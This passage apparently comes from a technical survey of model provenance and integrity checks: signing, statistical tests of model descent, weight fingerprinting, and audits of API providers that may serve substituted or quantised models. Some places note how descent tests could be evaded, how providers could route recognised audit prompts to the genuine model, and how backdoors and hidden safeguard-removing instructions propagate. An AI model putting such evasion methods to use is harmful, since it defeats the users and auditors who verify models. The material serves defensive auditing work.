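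Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, which sells AI security tools. Because a model usually consists of several files, the signing program first writes a manifest, a list of every file and its hash, and then signs the whole list. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were. A user checks a download in three steps:

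1. Use the public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
2. Compute the hash of each downloaded file and compare it with the manifest.
3. Check that the signer is the expected publisher.

The manifest can cover configuration files as well as weights. It would therefore expose a chat template that someone had altered after signing.

The third step is easy to neglect. Developers can sign through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online account, without having to look after a key. The user then has to tell the checking program which account to expect. Huynh and Hardouin could have put a valid signature on their Gagarin model from an account named "EleuterAI". A user who copied the account name from the fake page would have seen the check succeed. An attacker can also leave the signature out, so signing protects only users who refuse unsigned models.

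Adoption has begun with the large companies that designed the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the format as integrated into NGC and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, while HiddenLayer describes both sites as still adopting it. People upload most modified models to a different site, Hugging Face. Maruseac and colleagues plan to work with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, to add information such as training data sources and the hardware used. That would make a signed record more useful for tracing descent, though a signature on such a statement proves only who made the statement.

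### What a match proves and why harmless copies fail

According to Google (2025), signatures let users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. More precisely, a valid signature shows that the files are the ones the key holder signed. Like a matching hash, it doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original release, which the developer may have signed without knowing the backdoor was there.

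A mismatch is even less informative, because a hash depends on the exact bytes in a file. Quantisation breaks the match. Saving the same weights in another file format or splitting one large file into two also breaks it, even though every number in the model stays the same. All eighteen direct children of IBM's Granite 3.1 that Laufer and colleagues counted would fail a comparison with IBM's files, whether or not anyone had tampered with them.

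An inspector can resolve some of these cases by repeating the conversion. If the uploader names the quantisation program, its version and its settings, the inspector can run it on the signed original and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the upload. The hashes should match if the program always produces the same output from the same input. This could clear many quantised copies without a statistical test. It rarely works for fine-tunes, because uploaders seldom publish their training data and repeating a training run on different hardware usually gives slightly different weights.

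### A test of descent that uses only answers

In the tests that follow, a modified model is one derived from another model's weights, and a clean model is one trained independently. These tests can expose a developer who falsely claims to have trained a model from scratch. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, they can also help users identify which other models may have inherited it.

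Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, present a test that needs only the models' answers. Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than training from scratch, so a derived model should choose the same next token as its parent unusually often. No fixed rate of agreement indicates descent, however, because heavy fine-tuning lowers the rate and unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The test therefore uses control models, which resemble the claimed parent in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. It has five steps:

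1. Choose random short prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. Give every prompt to the suspect, the claimed parent and each control model, and record the most probable next token.
3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with the parent and how often it agrees with each control.
4. For each control, calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this large a gap in the parent's favour if the true rates of agreement were equal.
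5. Sort the p-values. With m controls, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/m, the next no more than 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if all of them pass.

Suppose a suspect agrees with its claimed parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with three controls on 450, 470 and 480. The p-values are 0.0009, 0.013 and 0.037. Each is below its limit (0.017, 0.025 and 0.05 respectively), so the test finds descent. If the closest control had agreed on 490 prompts, its p-value would have been 0.09 and the test would not have found descent.

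The fifth step is the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false success among the comparisons at 5% or less. This limit accounts only for random variation in the choice of prompts, not for two models being unusually similar for some other reason, such as training on the same data.

When the inspector has no particular parent to test, they can use a list of candidates. The program finds the model most similar to the suspect among the candidates and controls. If that model is a control, the program reports no descent. If it is a candidate, the program tests it against all the others.

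### Results on 600 public models

Nikolić and colleagues assembled two collections from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, with more than 600 models in all. The first covers ten general-purpose base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and their descendants. The second covers 57 smaller base models, including some specialised for medicine and programming. With 3,000 prompts and no parent specified, the test had a precision of 90% to 95% and found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The table shows the results with fewer prompts.

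| Prompts | First collection: precision | First collection: derived models found | Second collection: precision | Second collection: derived models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identified more derived models but lowered precision, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose an unrelated model agrees with the suspect 49% of the time and the best control agrees 48% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.33. With 30,000 prompts, it is 0.007, and the test may wrongly report that one model descends from the other.

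The test also can't find every derived model, however many prompts it uses. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second, and the test can't identify the right parent in the other cases.

Poor controls were a greater problem. With four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second. Programming models resemble each other, so if all the controls are general-purpose, any programming model can look like the parent of the one being tested. Inspectors can avoid some of these mistakes by choosing controls with the same speciality as the tested model.

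When the inspector named a parent in advance, precision was close to 100%. A false alarm then occurs only if the test picks the wrong parent and that parent is the one named. But many models in the collections were derived, including 383 of the 531 in the second, and precision would be lower if most suspects were independent.

The test can take little compute. Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500, with similar accuracy, by choosing prompts on which the candidate parents and controls disagreed most. An inspector can also reuse the answers of the base model and controls for every suspect. Checking a million models against one compromised base would take about 500 million one-token answers, no more than the ToxScreen look-up would need for 140 models.

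However, they tested no model with more than 4 billion weights, and they assumed that whoever modified the model wasn't trying to evade the test. Someone who knew about the test could add noise to the outputs or train the model to disagree with its parent on short random prompts.

### Matching disguised weights

Weights provide stronger evidence, but a direct comparison is easy to defeat. Someone can reorder a model's internal units, flip signs or rescale matrices so that almost every weight changes while the model gives the same answers. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies which of these changes preserve a model's behaviour and presents a test designed to undo or ignore them.

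The test starts with the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each position in the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. Using the tokens that both models share, a program compares every column of one matrix with every column of the other and finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity, ignoring signs. Suppose the columns are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) in the first model and (0, −3, −1) and (1, 0, 2) in the second. The best matching pairs the first model's first column with the second model's second column. It also pairs the two remaining columns, whose opposite signs show that someone flipped the sign of one of them.

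The program applies the same reordering and sign changes to the query and key matrices of each layer. It then compares the matrices using centred kernel alignment, a measure that depends on the dot products between rows. For example, (3, 4) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 11. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), whose dot product is still 11. An attacker therefore can't hide a model's origin by rotating these matrices. The score is the average over all layers, and the comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

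Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included models that developers had fine-tuned, trained on trillions more tokens, adapted to images or sound, or pruned by removing parts of the network. The AUC was 1.00. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5% similarity, while most fine-tuned models scored above 99%.

For a 1-billion-weight model made by pruning Llama 3 8B, the reported distance from the unrelated pairs is only 12 standard deviations, compared with about 355 for a typical fine-tune. That corresponds to a similarity of about 3.8%, so a user who set the threshold at 10% would miss the pair, even though the method ranked it correctly.

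The test raised no false alarms on 90 unrelated pairs, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 3.3%. This bound is optimistic, because the pairs came from only twenty models and weren't independent. The reported detection rate of 100% at a 1% false positive rate adds little, since a single false alarm among 90 pairs would put the rate above 1%.

The older methods in the comparison did worse. REEF, which compares models' internal activity, gave some unrelated pairs similarities above 95% and detected only 30% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. HuRef, which uses their weights, detected 87% overall but only half of the models that had gone through extensive further training.

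### Products that survive rescaling

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostSpec, a method that does not need to undo a disguise. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices affect the model's behaviour through their product, as do the value and output matrices. Suppose the query and key matrices were single numbers, 6 and 2. Doubling the first and halving the second would change both weights, but their product would still be 12 and the model would behave as before.

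For each layer, GhostSpec multiplies the query matrix by the transposed key matrix, and the value matrix by the output matrix. It calculates the singular values of both products, keeps the largest ones and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Reordering a product's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values, so it doesn't disguise a model's descent either. GhostSpec then averages the squared differences between the two models' values. If one model has more layers, it looks for the best alignment between their layers and applies a penalty for each layer it skips.

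The better of GhostSpec's two versions had an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 pairs involving Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. Wang and colleagues don't give the mix of pairs in their summary of results, but the F1 scores of the six methods they compared are consistent with 38 related and 17 unrelated pairs. On that mix, GhostSpec missed one related pair and raised no false alarms. With only 17 unrelated pairs, its false positive rate could still be as high as 16%, and the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same pairs. REEF had an F1 score of 0.961 on these pairs but did poorly in the AWM study, which shows how much such results depend on the choice of pairs and threshold.

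Wang and colleagues also used GhostSpec in a public dispute over the origin of Huawei's Pangu-Pro-MoE. Pangu-Pro-MoE scored 0.93 for similarity to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 for similarity to a fine-tune of that model. Wang and colleagues call this a potential connection that needs more evidence. Their caution is justified, because Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78 in the same comparison, although their developers trained them independently.

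### Which model is the parent

Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two related models came first. Yu and Wang (2025), in *Neural Phylogeny*, tried to infer the order from the size of the weights. Under simplified assumptions about training, they proved that weights move further from their starting point over time. In practice, the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) also tends to grow, so the model with the smaller norm is probably the parent. For example, if fine-tuning changes the weights from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4), the norm rises from 5 to 5.5.

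This rule was right for 95% to 97% of parent-child pairs among image generators based on Stable Diffusion and 89% of those based on Llama 2. For Llama 3 it was right only 58% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers had also used a tenth of the models to select which weights to measure. The argument for the rule concerns further training, so we have no reason to expect it to work on quantised or merged copies.

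Yu and Wang then trained a neural network to predict from the weights of two models whether one is the parent of the other. They collected 366 models based on Stable Diffusion and 95 based on Llama from Hugging Face, and tested the network on pairs of these models. It correctly classified every pair as related or unrelated. It also identified the parent in 97% to 99% of the Stable Diffusion pairs, 92% of the Llama 2 pairs and 80% of the Llama 3 pairs.

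Longer chains of descent are harder to trace. In a separate experiment, Yu and Wang fine-tuned small image classifiers three times in succession. The trained detector was correct about 88% of the time for links between the original models and their children or grandchildren, but only 74% of the time for great-grandchildren. In a repository where some families have five generations, an inspector may identify the family correctly and still choose the wrong reference model.

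### Five hundred billion pairs

Reconstructing the family tree of a whole repository is much harder than testing one suspected pair. N models form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a million models form about 500 billion. If every derived model has one parent, at most 999,999 of these are parent-child pairs, or about two in a million. With so few true pairs, even a very low false positive rate will make many of the reported links false.

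Yu and Wang's accuracy figures imply that between 25% and 87% of their test pairs were related, depending on the base model. Perfect recognition of related pairs in such a sample doesn't show that a detector could pick out two related pairs in a million.

The table shows how many false links an inspector should expect when comparing all the models with one another and when comparing each with a shortlist of 150 base models.

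| False positive rate per pair | All pairs (500 billion) | Shortlist of 150 base models (150 million pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 billion | 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 50 million | 15,000 |
| 0.0001% | 500,000 | 150 |

Suppose a test found all the parent-child pairs. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, only 2% of the pairs it reported would be real. At 0.0001%, or one in a million, two-thirds would be real.

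Showing that a test is this reliable would take about 3 million unrelated pairs without a false match. Forming that many pairs would take 2,450 independently trained models, compared with the twenty models Zeng and colleagues used. The true requirement would be higher, because pairs that share a model tend to share errors.

These figures don't account for the difficulty of excluding relatives other than parent and child. A base model and 999 direct fine-tunes form 999 parent-child pairs and 498,501 sibling pairs. Siblings also have similar weights, so a test that perfectly detected shared origin would report about 500 times as many links as the family tree contains. An inspector would need a further step to find the parent in each group.

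Computing time is another obstacle. At 30 seconds per pair, Zeng and colleagues' method would take one graphics processor about 475,000 years to compare all the pairs. Programs can make each comparison faster by storing a compact fingerprint of each model, such as its singular values, and searching for close matches, but this doesn't reduce the number of chances for a false match.

### Shortlists and Cisco's kit

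A shortlist of base models reduces the computing time and the number of false links. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit includes one, with fingerprints for about 150 base models from more than 45 families. Comparing a million models with these takes 150 million comparisons, instead of the 500 billion needed to compare every pair. If the dimensions of the weight matrices left only five possible base models for each suspect, 5 million comparisons would remain, and Zeng and colleagues' method could make them in under five years on one graphics processor.

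Shortlists also miss some relatives. If a model's base isn't on the list, the search can't find the correct match. A filter on matrix dimensions would exclude many pruned models, including the 1-billion-weight descendant of Llama 3 8B that Zeng and colleagues' method barely distinguished from unrelated models.

Reporting only the best match for each suspect limits the number of false links, because a million models can then produce at most a million links. A minimum score can remove best matches that are still poor. This approach suits an inspector who wants to find a base model for comparison, but it works less well for merged models, which have several parents.

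Uploaders' own records give the shortest list of pairs to check. They name a parent for fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face, so a million models would need at most 300,000 checks. Most of these claims are probably true, so a confirmed link is very likely to be correct. A failed check is harder to interpret, because tests also miss real links. If all 300,000 claims were true and a test recognised 80% to 90% of derived models, as Nikolić and colleagues' did, it would fail to confirm 30,000 to 60,000 of them.

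When the models' configurations don't show whether they are related, Cisco's kit compares five features of the weights, including the relationships between token embeddings, the small normalisation layers, and the raw values in corresponding layers. It runs on an ordinary processor and stores the results for later searches.

The kit leaves the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, out of its score. StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer but don't share weights, so counting it would produce false links. Matching architectures can also produce false links, since many developers build independent models to the same design. Cisco nevertheless says identical architecture specifications are enough to classify two models as related, but it also reports that the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the Llama design. Cisco's description doesn't make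 fully clear when a shared design is enough and when the kit also checks the weights.

Cisco sells AI security products and chose the test pairs itself. An independent test on a large set of unrelated models with the same architecture would be more informative than Cisco's small benchmark.

### How Composer 2's origin came to light

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without saying it was based on another company's. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing the tool's network traffic through a proxy server. The traffic contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs.

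The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports instead that Kimi employees discovered the connection by examining the model. Both accounts could be true, but the one about network traffic is more specific, and Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports the same model name. The best-documented evidence was therefore a label that Cursor had failed to hide, and VentureBeat adds that the company soon hid it.

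Cursor quickly confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes two stages of further training, first on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then with reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. Because Composer 2 is heavily modified and its parent is confirmed, it is a useful case for judging what tests of descent could have achieved.

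Cisco cites Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of why organisations need provenance tools. Cisco's own kit couldn't have helped Cursor's customers, though, because it requires downloadable weights and Cursor offers the model only as a service. AWM, GhostSpec and neural phylogeny have the same limitation. Someone with the weights would have had a good chance of recognising the parent, since Zeng and colleagues' method identified a Qwen2.5 coding model after training on a further 5.5 trillion tokens.

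The test based on answers would have been less certain to work. It relies on the modification being small compared with the original training, but a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. The test also requires giving Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 identical short prompts, which would have been difficult for a customer because Cursor's tool adds its own instructions and tool descriptions to each prompt.

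Customers may care about a model's parent even if they have no reason to suspect a backdoor. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor built its next model on the same version of Kimi K2.5. According to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), the company had told two US House committees by November 2026 that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

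## Audits of commercial model services

Many users of open-weight models pay a company to run them instead of downloading them. These users can't hash the files or read the weights, so they don't know whether the company runs the model it advertises. A company can save money by quantising the model or by answering with a cheaper one.

An equality test checks whether a service's answers come from the model it claims to run. It is stricter than a test of descent, because a quantised or fine-tuned copy descends from that model but isn't the model the customer chose. In this section, a clean service runs the reference weights and a modified one runs anything else, unless a study defines these terms differently.

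### Model equality testing

Because the weights are public, an auditor can run the reference model and see how it answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this into a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain:

1. Choose 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages.
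2. Draw 250 answers from the service and 250 from the reference weights, an average of ten per prompt, with the same sampling settings.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt, position by position. The similarity of two answers is the share of positions where they have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

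5. Draw two sets from the reference weights 1,000 times and calculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the observed one. Flag the service if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12% of positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14%, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 11%. The distance is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.11, or 0.04. If the service ran the reference weights, all three averages would be about 12% and the distance would be close to zero.

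At the 5% level, the test had a median true positive rate of 77.4% against quantised copies and copies with a watermark (a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text). The rate varied greatly between models. The test flagged a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B only 12% of the time. When both sets came from the same weights, it raised false alarms 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

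The test also flagged fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore be able to detect fine-tuning without guessing what the training data was about, but a test with 25 random prompts could easily miss a direct edit to a single fact.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

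In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, where each endpoint served one of four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as unmodified, so they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They tested each endpoint on ten samples of answers at a 1% significance level, and failed it if at least half of the tests flagged it.

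Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Amazon's, all four of Perplexity's, two of Groq's and one of Fireworks'. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

Passing the audit was weak evidence that a smaller model was unmodified. Under the audit's rules, the test never flagged a deliberately made 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, and it flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in only 12% of trials. But it flagged 8-bit copies of the 70-billion-parameter models at least 92% of the time.

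When about a third of endpoints deviate, most alarms are correct even at an ordinary error rate. A test with a true positive rate of 77.4% and a false positive rate of 5% would have a precision of 89%. If only one service in a thousand were modified, the same test would have a precision of 1.5%.

The one-third figure is uncertain. If the 31 endpoints were a random sample, the true share could be from about 21% to 53%. Eight of the eleven failures came from two companies, so the sample size is effectively smaller than 31. The share may also differ elsewhere in the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found evidence consistent with deceptive claims at some of their endpoints.

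### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider could recognise an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times and answer those prompts with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Get one answer to each from the service and 100 from the reference model.
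2. Score every answer with the reference model. At each position, find the rank of the chosen token among all possible next tokens, where 1 is the most probable. Take the logarithm of each rank and average them over the answer.
3. For each prompt, find what share of the reference answers score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the service runs the reference model.

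For example, an answer whose tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 has a score of 0.27, the average of 0, 0, 1.10 and 0. If 80 of the 100 reference answers score lower and none tie, the share is 0.80.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n shares sorted from smallest to largest as r₁ to rₙ, it is:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spaced shares would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, while shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 give a statistic of 0.39. The second set suggests that the service chooses less probable tokens than the reference model does.

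Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that use a cheaper copy for only some requests. They varied the share of answers from a quantised copy from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. Both tests in the table used 100 answers from the service.

| Quantised copy | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
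| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

The rank-based test did better on all three 4-bit copies, though only barely for Llama. Neither test was useful for 8-bit copies. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of clean services, so a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance.

### Checks that fail

Customers might try simpler checks first. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that most of them can't detect quantisation:

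- **Text classifiers:** Classifiers trained to tell an original model's answers from those of its 8-bit copy were right 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.
- **Asking the model what it is:** Models often named their family and developer, but gave correct details about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model give a false name.
- **Benchmarks:** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model.
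- **Exact comparison:** When Cai and colleagues told both sides to choose the most probable token every time, the services' answers still never exactly matched those of a local copy in 100 prompts.

Model equality testing was also poor at detecting partial substitution. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the level expected by chance.

Token probabilities are more informative than text because they change whenever the weights do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities of one output token. But many services don't return these probabilities, and a provider that wants to avoid scrutiny can withdraw them.

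### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Language models are poor at choosing at random, and different models favour different answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models for a random number from 1 to 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner turned these habits into a fingerprint for each of 165 models available through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The 40 questions consisted of ten tasks, such as naming a colour, naming a city or flipping a coin, each posed in four languages. Bruckner asked most models each question 30 times and the most expensive ones 15 times. The whole study collected 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

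The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, averaged over the questions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. For example, if one model always answers "heads" and the other does so half the time, their distance on that question is 0.31.

To measure errors, Bruckner split each model's answers in half. Comparing the two halves gave 165 genuine pairs, and comparing halves from different models gave 27,060 impostor pairs. The method rejected 7.3% of genuine pairs and accepted 7.3% of impostor pairs at the threshold where the two error rates were equal. Both rates were 10.6% with eight questions (about 120 one-word answers) instead of 40. The impostors were other models, so these figures don't measure how well the method detects a quantised copy.

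The 7.3% figure is also too optimistic for a customer whose reference answers come from a different provider. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the genuine pairs were the same model at two providers. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of impostor pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by describing them as differing more than two distinct models typically do. Distinct models were typically 0.463 apart. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, one of the study's examples of a deviation, were 0.392 apart.

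If all 34 pairs ran the same weights, a threshold that caught 95% of impostors would have falsely flagged ten of the pairs (29%). At a prevalence of one third, precision would be 62%. If some providers had changed the model, some of the ten flags were correct and the false positive rate was lower, but the answers alone can't show whether any provider did.

### Harmless causes of deviation

All these tests compare answers, which can change even when the weights haven't. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the graphics processor, the software and the number of requests the server handles at once. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost equally likely, and every later token may then change too.

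Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of hardware by running the same three models on two types of graphics processor. At an intended false positive rate of 5%, the rank-based test flagged the second processor 6% to 9% of the time, and the model equality test flagged it 8% to 14% of the time.

Formatting can cause a much larger error. Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The model equality test flagged the service 100% of the time, but only 21% after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. The rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time without this correction.

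The auditor's own set-up can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues found that the default chat template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date into every prompt, but they could tell from the services' token counts that the services used a different template. If they hadn't noticed, they would have compared answers to different prompts. A service that ran the right weights would also have failed at least 97% of the time if its temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

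Some providers also discourage repetition or add a standard instruction to every prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such choices. It calculates how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. An answer's z value is the number of standard deviations by which its total surprise exceeds the total expected under the model. For example, if the total is 40 and the expected total is 25 with a standard deviation of 4, z is 3.75. The test first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero, which removes shifts that affect all the answers. It then counts the answers with z above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the claimed model with 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

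The test's false positive rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. When they left repetition penalties out of the honest settings, the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, involving an earlier version of the same model, it never detected the substitution. With thresholds that allowed for the same honest settings, the rank-based and model equality tests detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

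The test gains this tolerance partly by counting services with quantised weights as honest, so it is designed to detect a different model, not a compressed copy of the right one. Mei and colleagues chose the honest endpoints using the providers' own descriptions and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting, so some of those endpoints could have been serving an undisclosed substitute.

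Other recent tests have cleaner results but few controls. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions with no false positives among 16 controls, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found no more false alarms than expected when comparing two runs of the same 16-bit model, but its ability to detect a 4-bit copy depended on the prompts and the model.

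### Repeated monitoring

A service can change the day after it passes an audit, so some auditors test it repeatedly, but each test can raise a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 5%, an unchanged endpoint tested daily for 23 days has a 69% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Hourly tests at the same rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days. They looked for prompts on which two next tokens were almost tied, because even a small change to the weights can make the model output the same one every time. They recorded 50 answers to each of up to five such prompts, then collected three more answers to each prompt every day.

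To exclude brief fluctuations, the researchers counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the original ones for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Changes at eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public change log confirmed that one occurred because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. Similar redirects may explain two others.

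The four-day rule removes most random errors, but a permanent move to different hardware could still satisfy it. This kind of monitoring also compares a service only with its own past, so it would not detect a wrong model that the provider was already running on the first day.

### Intent and harm

A deviation doesn't show that a provider meant to deceive anyone. Together AI announced its redirection, and Bruckner presents the differences between providers as statistical findings with possible innocent causes, such as updated weights or permitted quantisation. A deviation doesn't show that the service is worse, either. Gao and colleagues measured how often different versions of Llama 3.1 8B solved a set of programming problems:

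| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Result of the audit | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 32-bit | Accepted as clean | 67% |
| Reference, 16-bit | Accepted as clean | 39% |
| Azure | Passed | 72% |
| Fireworks | Failed | 68% |
| Amazon | Failed | 52% |
| Groq | Failed | 26% |
| Perplexity | Failed | 6% |

Fireworks' service failed the audit but did as well as the 32-bit reference. The auditors accepted the 16-bit reference as clean, although it did much worse than Fireworks. Perplexity's very low score is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show the cause.

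The tests also can't distinguish harmful from harmless fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained some copies of two models on Alpaca, the harmless instruction set, and others on harmful answers. The rank-based test detected changes in both kinds of copy within one pass through the data. It also detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safeguards, even though such instructions don't change the model's weights.

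Real incidents have had similar causes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite three in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions because of rogue employees or faulty updates. They also cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. An audit might have detected these problems, but explaining them would still have required an investigation inside the company.

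### Hardware attestation

Because answers are indirect evidence of which model is running, Cai and colleagues turn to trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor protected even from the machine's operator. The hardware computes hashes of the software and weights it loads, then signs them with a key certified by the chip's maker. The customer compares these hashes with the published ones. Like other hash checks, this comparison almost never flags unmodified weights.

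The slowdown from this protection seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one graphics processor with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection increased the time to the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds and reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, output was 15% slower.

The main obstacle to attestation is that providers have to take part. Customers also need published hashes for the weights and the serving software, and have to trust the chip's maker. Their connection must end inside the protected environment, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another. Like a signature on a downloaded file, attestation can't rule out a backdoor in the developer's own release.

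## Surveys of public model repositories

In the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints, about a third of the services deviated from the reference weights. There is no comparable figure for public repositories, where researchers have mostly counted altered models by searching for the words uploaders use to describe them. These counts cover only the removal of safeguards, so a model that still has its safeguards counts as clean.

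### Counting models by keyword

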